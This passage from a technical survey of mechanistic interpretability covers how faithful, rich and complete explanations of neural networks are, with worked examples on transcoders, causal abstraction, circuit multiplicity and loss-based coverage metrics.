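The result also depends on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues checked an earlier explanation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they treated internal states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed, ε was 0.000335, meaning there were no mismatches in the test data. When they compared the second step's values to one decimal place, ε was 1. They acknowledge that the lenient rule ignores variation that makes no difference later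 on, but also weakens the check of the internal state that the extra conditions were meant to provide.

### A false feature in a toy model

An explanation can match a layer's outputs and still get the layer's mechanism wrong. Olah (2025) shows this with transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A transcoder's features replace the layer's computation, and they can be clear and predict the layer's outputs accurately while computing them in a different way. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only redescribes the activity at one place in a network, so clear features that account for that activity are a valid description of it.

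Olah starts with a layer that he can write down exactly. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and for each entry xᵢ of the input, the layer computes

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

This is the absolute value of xᵢ. For xᵢ = −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the right features, with one for the positive values of each entry and one for the negative values.

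Next, Olah makes one particular input appear again and again:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

In his experiment with light repetition, p makes up 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

to the output. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. To see how it works, take λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the three entries add up to 3, so the ReLU returns 1 and the feature outputs exactly p, which is the correct answer. On an input such as (0.5, 0, 0, …), the sum is only 0.5 and the feature stays at zero. The original layer has no special treatment of p and handles every entry separately. The transcoder has memorised something that the layer never did.

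Training favours the false feature because it penalises active features. Describing the layer's response to p correctly takes three active features, one for each non-zero entry, while the datapoint feature reproduces the same response alone. If p makes up 5 per cent of the data, using the datapoint feature lowers the average number of active features per input by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training penalised active features. The features for the first three entries remain, but they shift so that they are inactive on p.

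The two mechanisms give the same output for p, but they respond differently to small changes in p. If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (1, 0.9, 1). With the numbers above, the datapoint feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as if every output depended on every entry.

A Jacobian is a table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three entries, the Jacobians at p are:

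| | Layer: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Datapoint feature: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the loss. Here six entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians is expensive for a large layer, so he compares the responses to changes in a random direction v, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant:

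‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²

With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, although the features for the first three entries remained slightly distorted.

Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. His measure of memorisation is crude, and he doesn't claim that Jacobian matching is the ideal solution. Training might correct the Jacobian without making the transcoder more faithful, by adding features that have large weights but are barely active, with little loss of sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal in real networks. Researchers believe that real networks spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features, which would blur the Jacobian.

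A datapoint feature isn't always false. Language models probably memorise some texts, and if they do, a faithful transcoder should contain features for those texts. We can therefore tell whether a datapoint feature in a real transcoder is faithful only by comparing it with the behaviour of the layer itself.

The toy model also exposes a weakness in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. The transcoder's output closely matches the layer's output on the data, so it would pass a test that compared activity only at the end of each layer, even though it gets the mechanism within the layer wrong. Olah notes that replacing a network one layer at a time still limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, much as two sorting programs whose memory matched after every operation would probably have to be the same.

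### Shortcuts across layers

This limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, where a feature that reads from one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tested them on a toy network with a known mechanism. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them.

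The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers for all 16 possible inputs without any active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer, but the real network cannot produce the answer without its second layer. Training favors this shortcut because letting an active feature write to another layer adds little to the sparsity penalty, while activating a new feature in the later layer adds more.

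The evidence from real language models is less clear because nobody knows their true mechanisms. The researchers looked at how Gemma 2 2B recites a standard software licence. Ordinary transcoders, each trained to imitate one layer, suggested that the model combines general grammatical features with a little memorisation, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested almost pure memorisation. At least one of these accounts must be misleading, but the comparison alone can't show which.

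A reader of an online version asked the researchers to look for inputs on which the transcoder and the toy network give different outputs, arguing that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the test but disagreed with the definition. He replied that two networks could both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Their outputs would always match, but their circuits would differ. Lange is right that matching outputs do not prove that two networks share a mechanism. The proposed test would still be useful, because a difference in outputs would prove that the transcoder had the mechanism wrong.

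### Several circuits for one behaviour

If more than one explanation passes every test, the tests can't identify the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for this by training networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Different algorithms also passed the causal abstraction test, which swaps internal values, and one algorithm could fit different parts of the same network's activity.

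Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that every network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour. Both positions can be right if there is one true explanation but the usual criteria are too weak to single it out. We can't infer from tiny networks how common this problem is in large ones.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documents that describe the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested on GPT-2 Small whether two competent analysts, using the same tool with different but defensible settings, would file compatible descriptions. The model's task was again to complete sentences with the indirect object.

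The study varied seven choices: the method for finding the circuit, the method for overwriting activity, the replacement sentences, the score for judging circuits, the size threshold, the prompts, and the random sample of examples. Every option came from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit was. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Mahale had set the thresholds before the main run.

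| Measure | Result | Threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of analyses with different statements | 73.2% | More than 20% counts as unstable |
| Share of the most common statement | 41.1% | At least 80% to be fit for filing, under the loosest standard |

The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to late layers. Disagreement fell only to 59.4 per cent when every analysis used the same score for judging circuits, and standardising any other choice reduced it less.

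The analyses seem to have found different mechanisms, rather than describing the same one differently. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Their successes and failures on individual sentences also matched hardly more often than chance would predict. The circuits weren't arbitrary, though. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for randomly chosen circuits.

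The headline figure of 73.2 per cent is too high as a measure of disagreement about where the mechanism is, because the statements include circuit size and many pairs differ in size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed on the layers. This is a better estimate of disagreement about location, and it is still above the threshold. It is an average across circuit sizes. The largest circuits all led to the same statement, while 45 per cent of pairs of ten-connection circuits led to different ones.

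The study has other weaknesses. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and the rest came disproportionately from one of the four scores, comprehensiveness. The study also covers only one model and one task, though Mahale has planned a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Some disagreement between studies may simply come from small samples, or from researchers who stop testing when the result looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a statistical remedy. The tester first declares which inputs the claim covers and which internal changes, or interventions, count as tests. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average score over both, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each test n, the method gives a range Cₙ such that

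P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that none of the ranges is ever wrong. The tester can therefore look at the results as often as they like and stop at any point, whereas an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The tester can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, because the method reweights the results so that they still estimate the average over the declared set. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best one still has to make a further correction.

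Asiaee applied this to circuits for the indirect object task. The test runs the network on a corrupted sentence, copies in the circuit's activity from the original sentence, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns:

recovery = (score after copying − corrupted score) / (original score − corrupted score)

Certifying that a circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for an older, more cautious statistical method.

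The guarantee holds only for the declared interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between images in both the original and the compressed version. When each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, one compressed version agreed with the original 98.4 per cent of the time and was certified to agree at least 90 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, that version agreed only 55.9 per cent of the time, and no compressed version was certified at the 90 per cent level.

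A certificate also doesn't show that the explanation has the right mechanism. A circuit of three name-mover heads was certified at the same recovery of 0.90 after 110 tests, almost as quickly as the circuit of 13. These heads act near the end of the computation, so copying their activity also copies the results of earlier heads that the small circuit leaves out. Asiaee says that the method makes the estimate of a score reliable, and that whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure is a separate problem.

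## What makes one explanation richer than another?

Two explanations can be equally true of a network and still differ in how much meaningful structure they convey. Take the name task from the previous section, where GPT-2 Small has to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. An explanation of this behaviour could convey at least six kinds of structure, listed here roughly from the least meaningful to the most:

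| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Marked inputs | The words "Mary" and "John" matter |
| Named parts | These 26 attention heads matter |
| Wiring | These heads pass information to those heads |
| Concepts attached to parts | These heads signal which name is repeated |
| An algorithm over the concepts | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other |
| The problem being solved | Name the person who receives the drink |

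This order agrees fairly well with two schemes that researchers already use, but it is not an established scale, and it fails in some cases.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might represent prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits perform those steps.

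Named parts and wiring belong to the implementation level, concepts and algorithms to the algorithmic level, and the problem being solved to the computational level. Marked inputs do not clearly fit any of these levels, because they only describe how the output depends on the input. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare methods that mark inputs to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and response, without mental processes.

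Davies and Khakzar divide work on the algorithmic level into semantic interpretation, which describes what a network represents, such as parts of speech, and algorithmic interpretation, which describes the operations the network carries out on those representations. For example, "these heads signal which name is repeated" is a semantic claim, and "the network then drops that name" is an algorithmic one.

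### Where the orderings disagree

Neither a semantic account nor an algorithmic account is richer overall when each contains information the other lacks. For example, a sparse autoencoder might yield thousands of named features without showing how the network uses them, while a circuit might show how twenty parts work together without showing what any of them represents.

It is also unclear whether describing the problem a system solves gives the richest explanation. "It adds prices" is a meaningful description of a cash register, but it leaves out how the register works, and a customer could discover it by watching. He et al. hold that each level contributes something the others lack, but they call the computational level "perhaps primary", recommend studying behaviour at that level first, and say that research on networks has neglected it in favour of implementation. Their reasons concern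 where research should start, so those reasons don't show that a computational description conveys more structure than an algorithm does.

*Interpretive Validity* (2026), a set of criteria for judging claims about mechanisms, ranks the levels by how much evidence a claim needs. In its example, the claim that an attention head "is a name-mover" could mean that the head's activity affects the answer, that the head carries out the copying step of an algorithm, or that its function is to identify indirect objects. Removing the head supports only the claim about its activity. The claim about copying also needs a test that swaps internal values. For the claim about function, one part of the document requires evidence from other network architectures as well, while another requires only a study of behaviour across many prompts. The weaker requirement seems more reasonable, since what one network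 does shouldn't depend on what other networks do.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no level of explanation is privileged. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the true level of biology. The most useful level for explaining a neural network depends on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

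That is a good argument against a single ranking by usefulness, but we can still compare the richness of some explanations. One explanation is richer than another if it contains all of the other's meaningful structure and adds more. For example, an account that gives both the algorithm for the name task and the heads that carry out each step is richer than one that gives only the algorithm or only the heads. Many pairs of explanations can't be compared this way.

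### Why more detail is not more richness

A printout of all the weights is more detailed than any algorithm, yet it conveys almost no meaningful structure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly gives a formal definition under which every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

Extra detail can also mislead. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is more specific than "because the target was red", but it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

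They describe three ways to remove detail from an account of a network: drop a variable, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable. One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

output = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) / 2

For the inputs 5 and 3, the nodes hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop y₃, merge y₁ and y₂, and keep only the information about which input is larger. This leaves a simple algorithm that checks whether x₁ is larger, then outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if it isn't. The algorithm is much less detailed than the equations and easier to understand. It always gives the right output, but that doesn't establish that the network works this way.

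### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the main formal method for testing whether a meaningful algorithm describes a network. It treats both as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm with its own set of values inside the network, and specifies how to translate between them. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm:

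τ(result of the network after change i) = result of the algorithm after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm.

The usual change is an interchange intervention. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some internal values with the ones the network computes on a different input, the source. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we hypothesize that the network computes S = x + y and then adds z. The network's ordinary outputs can't confirm this, because every order of addition gives the same total.

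Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 9). If S takes its value from the source, the algorithm outputs 10 + 3 = 13. The tester now runs the network on the base and copies in the source's activity at the place that supposedly holds S. The output depends on what that place really holds:

| What the place holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
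| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + z | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

A single swap could match by luck, so testers try many. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of swaps where the network and the algorithm agree / number of swaps tried

The same test refutes the account of the network that finds the larger number. If the base is (3, 5) and the source is (9, 1), the source's first number is larger, so after the swap the algorithm outputs the base's first number, 3. In the network, the swap sets y₁ to 8 and y₂ to 0, while y₃ stays at 8, so the output is (8 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 8. Geiger and colleagues present the algorithm as an exact abstraction, but it fails this swap because y₁ and y₂ also hold the size of the difference between the inputs. The algorithm "add half the difference to half the sum" is about as simple and correctly predicts 8.

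### Variables spread over several neurons

A network may spread a variable across several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons that hold 2S − z and 2z − S, and outputs their sum. They hold 3 and 3 for the base (1, 2, 3), and 11 and 8 for the source (4, 6, 9). Swapping the first neuron gives 11 + 3 = 14 and swapping the second gives 3 + 8 = 11, but the algorithm predicts 13. However, S always equals two-thirds of the first neuron plus one-third of the second, and z equals one-third of the first plus two-thirds of the second.

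An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates like these. The tester applies the map, replaces the value of the S coordinate, and converts the result back into neuron values. Here S becomes 10 and z stays at 3, so the neurons hold 17 and −4, and the output is 13.

This map is linear, so it only adds up fixed multiples of the neurons' values. Researchers usually have to find it by training. In distributed alignment search, which *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes, training adjusts a rotation of the activity until swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used causal abstraction to argue that the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition.

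A high faithfulness score means little if the explanation's predictions are easy to meet. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers and tested several explanations of which numbers the model had already added at each layer. The explanation that it had already added all three scored perfectly at every layer. But this explanation predicts only that copying activity from a run on other numbers will make the model output their total, which will happen at any layer if enough of the activity is copied.

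### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can
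- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer
- in every layer, some activity leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to match the algorithm's sequence of steps

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose the network adds x and y first, but someone claims it adds y and z first. If the claim were true, the swap above would give 1 + 15 = 16. Every input leaves different activity, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activity and look up y + z. Some activity makes the network output 16, so the map can convert the swapped values into that activity. The claim passes the test only because the map supplies the sum y + z that the network was claimed to compute.

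Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. In one task, a small network saw two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no if only one did. The algorithm compares the items in each pair, then compares the two results. With a linear map, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were easiest to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear map, itself a ten-layer network, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons were. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

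The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training didn't always find one. Another algorithm copied the first item and did everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on choosing the right name. The algorithm checked whether the names in a sentence followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models of every size while the models' weights were still random. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model's performance improved.

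A random network has not learned any algorithm for choosing names, so the algorithm must have come from the map. These experiments go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task. In another experiment, accuracy was low on sentences with names that were not in the map's training data, which suggests that the map had memorised particular names.

Linear maps can miss information that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can make almost any algorithm fit the network. Small networks trained to repeat sequences can store information non-linearly, with a symbol as a direction in their activity and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that nobody has found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

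Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activity. A powerful probe can learn to work out the property for itself. In an extreme example from Davies and Khakzar, developers attach a language model to an image-recognition network and train it to write captions. The language model is in effect a probe, but its ability to write them doesn't come from the image network. Sutter and colleagues say the debate over how powerful a probe should be was never settled.

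### Replies to the dilemma

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that physical systems implement computations far too easily if implementation is defined loosely. They still think a loose definition is useful, because an experimenter can use even a very complicated map to work out how to change the network to get each effect the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense is a good explanation of the network's behaviour.

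They think a good explanation should help predict behaviour in new situations. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A map fitted only to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on changed versions of a task.

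This account of what an explanation needs is convincing, but it requires a demanding test of generalisation. The map scored perfectly on random Pythia models with test examples it had not seen in training, so success on new examples of the same kind isn't enough. The test with unfamiliar names was more revealing. High accuracy is better evidence for a rich description if the same kind of map does badly on an untrained network and well on unfamiliar inputs.

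Other researchers would restrict the algorithms. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a conference presentation, proposes taking the variables from linguistic theory, for example from rules about which vowels can occur together in a word. This would rule out arbitrary algorithms, but an unrestricted map could fit a rule from linguistic theory to a random network as easily as it could fit an arbitrary algorithm.

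The way a swap works can also cause problems. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching change, this may not show where the network represents each variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with swaps that push a network into internal states it wouldn't normally reach. In the adding network, the swapped values 17 and −4 are harmless because the input (4, 6, 3) produces the same values. With a complicated map, there is no guarantee that any input would produce the swapped values.

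### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

If several explanations fit a network, researchers need other reasons to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework first requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, make testable predictions and describe a step-by-step causal process. They then compare explanations by virtues drawn from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science.

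Some of these virtues concern how well an explanation fits the data, and others are closer to richness:

| Virtue | What it measures | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data it was built on | Fit |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes new data | Fit |
| Precision | How narrow its predictions are | Richness |
| Simplicity | How few entities it needs, or how short it is | Richness |
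| Unification | How far it ties separate observations together | Richness |
| Being hard to vary | Whether small changes would make it worse | Both |
| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general principles | Richness |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of the virtues a formula. For observations x₁, x₂, … and an explanation E, unification is the expected value of

log [ P(x₁, x₂, … given E) / (P(x₁ given E) × P(x₂ given E) × …) ]

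Co-explanation measures how much more probable the observed data are under an explanation than they would be if the explanation treated each part of the data separately. Suppose an explanation predicts that two attention heads are always active together, and that this happens half the time. The probability that both are active is then 1/2, but it would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the explanation treated the heads separately. When both are active, co-explanation is therefore log₂((1/2) / (1/4)) = 1 bit, while an explanation that treats the heads as unrelated scores zero.

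Simplicity is harder to define because different measures of it can give conflicting results. Developers of sparse autoencoders usually count active features, which treats every feature as equally simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count the bits needed to describe the explanation. They report that this avoided unwanted splitting of features into smaller ones and gave a principled way to choose the number of features.

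An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its balance of accuracy and complexity:

log(accuracy) − complexity

These formulas measure how compact and connected an explanation's structure is, but not whether it uses familiar concepts, which are also part of richness. If someone replaced "name" and "repeated" in the account of GPT-2 Small with arbitrary symbols for the same things, the account would make the same predictions and could be just as short, but most readers would learn much less from it. Unification also doesn't guarantee truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite research on conspiracy theories, which are often unusually good at connecting separate facts.

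They also rated four methods. Clustering groups similar inputs or internal states and uses a typical member to stand for each group. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level, and better explanations allow shorter proofs and higher guarantees. The ratings cover how well each method takes a virtue into account, so they aren't scores for particular explanations. These are three of the ratings:

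| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step causal account | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Testable predictions | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| General laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise circuit research for poor unification, because researchers usually study one behaviour at a time, even when two tasks share parts of the network. They also find sparse autoencoders too easy to adjust, since researchers can keep adding features, and some features hardly affect the network's output. They consider compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but when they wrote, nobody yet knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. They rated these methods by their own judgement, using written descriptions of good, moderate and poor performance.

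## How much of the model does an explanation account for?

An explanation can be faithful and rich and still leave out most of what a network does. The account of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name covers one kind of sentence, but the model also processes many other kinds of text. Researchers who hope to explain whole networks therefore need to measure how much an explanation covers. Most use a continuous scale from none of the network's behavior to all of it.

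### Drop-in replacements

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes Olah's view that researchers might one day turn a neural network back into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant identical inputs and outputs, or something more like capturing all the important elements. He doubted that either was possible, because networks are continuous and readable code is discrete.

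Gabriel Goh of OpenAI, who had discussed his reply with Olah, answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round numbers. His working standard was that an interpretable network should be able to replace the original without affecting its final accuracy. This allows researchers to round weights or remove those that don't affect accuracy, but Goh said his team was not interested in interpretable approximations. On discreteness, he thought people could also understand numerical code, such as SIFT, a hand-designed algorithm for finding distinctive points in images.

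Wei Dai suggested trying the idea on a toy network of about 100 neurons, and Goh replied that the team was already working on a fairly sophisticated vision model. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team reverse engineered the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and built artificial versions by hand. The artificial neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals. Few explanations have passed such a direct test. But the test covered only one family of neurons, and the match was only approximate, so the result fell short of Goh's standard.

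A replacement can match the original model's accuracy and still behave differently. Two image classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones. A tester therefore has to compare the two models' outputs image by image.

### The fraction of loss recovered

For language models, researchers usually judge a replacement by its loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 4.0 to about 2 per cent.

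To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the activity at one place in the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss again. They then compare this loss with the model's own loss and with a baseline:

fraction of loss recovered = (baseline loss − explanation's loss) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

Suppose the baseline is 10.8, which is roughly the loss from giving 50,000 tokens equal probability. If the model's loss is 3.0 and the explanation's is 4.0, the fraction is 6.8 / 7.8, or 87 per cent. With a baseline of 7.5 and the same two losses, the fraction is 3.5 / 4.5, or 78 per cent.

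The usual baseline is the loss after setting the activity to zero, and *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use it. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) objects to this baseline for the residual stream, the running total that carries information from one layer to the next. Setting the stream to zero does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score highly.

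This is a problem when somebody reads 87 per cent as the share of the model that the explanation accounts for. It doesn't affect the ranking of two autoencoders at the same place in the same model, because the baseline and the model's loss are then fixed, and the autoencoder with the lower loss always gets the higher score.

### Equivalent training compute

Lowering a language model's loss from 4.0 to 3.0 takes far more training than lowering it from 10.8 to 9.8, but both steps count the same in the fraction of loss recovered. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead proposes measuring the computing power needed to train a language model with the same loss as the explanation.

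This conversion needs a rule that connects loss and compute. *The Journey Matters* (2025), a study of how training scales, assumes that the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the compute rises. For a loss L and compute C, this means

L = k × C^(−α)

where k and α are constants that researchers fit to data. A model that reaches only the loss L′ instead of L therefore needs a share (L / L′)^(1/α) of the compute. With an illustrative α of 0.05, a loss of 4.0 instead of 3.0 gives (3/4)^20 = 0.0032, or about 1/300 of the compute.

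For a model with a loss of 3.0, the two scales compare like this:

| Explanation's loss | Loss recovered, baseline 10.8 | Equivalent compute, α = 0.05 | Equivalent compute, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 99% | 52% | 72% |
| 3.5 | 94% | 5% | 21% |
| 4.0 | 87% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 5.0 | 74% | 0.004% | 0.6% |

The compute scale gives a much better idea of how far an explanation is from the model, but the last two columns show how sensitive it is to α, which is hard to estimate precisely. Researchers can avoid fitting a curve by finding a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, with the same loss. But in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) could give only rough figures because the loss of successive checkpoints didn't fall steadily on their test texts.

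Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, estimated that most sparse autoencoders would score between 1 and 10 per cent on the compute scale, or worse. The best published result he knew of was 10 per cent, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported for an autoencoder with 16 million features in GPT-4. That result came from replacing the activity at a single place in the model. Tracing a circuit of features through the model requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which can make the loss even worse.

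Newer results are somewhat better, at least for small models. Paulo and Belrose used Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. When they replaced one layer's computation with a transcoder, the model performed like a checkpoint trained on 25 per cent of the data. When they inserted one sparse autoencoder in the residual stream, the figure was about 10 per cent. To close the gap, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) instead adapts the language model to the autoencoder. Any improvement is then in the adapted model, which is not quite the same as the original model that needed explaining.

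*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits up a model's weights instead of its activity. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and its 24 main weight matrices break down into about 10,000 simple pieces that it uses at least occasionally. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, estimates how important each piece is for each token. On average, about 205 pieces matter for a given token.

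They then ran the model on these pieces alone and looked for the point in its training when it had the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent training compute | Loss recovered, baseline 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the pieces, all the time | 2.72 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Unimportant pieces turned down by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% | 98% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% | 97% |
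| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% | 96% |

The baseline in the last column is a uniform guess among the model's 50,277 tokens, and by that measure all four versions look nearly perfect. The 82 per cent is the least informative of the compute figures because it shows only that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. An explanation is supposed to pick out the pieces that matter for a particular token, and the versions that use only those pieces recover 8 to 12 per cent.

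Bushnaq and colleagues point out that they replaced a whole model, while the 10 per cent figure for GPT-4 was for one layer. This counts in their favour, but a four-layer model is far easier to explain than GPT-4. They also warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

### Precision and noise

Should an explanation aim to account for 100 per cent of a model? Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that we can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision.

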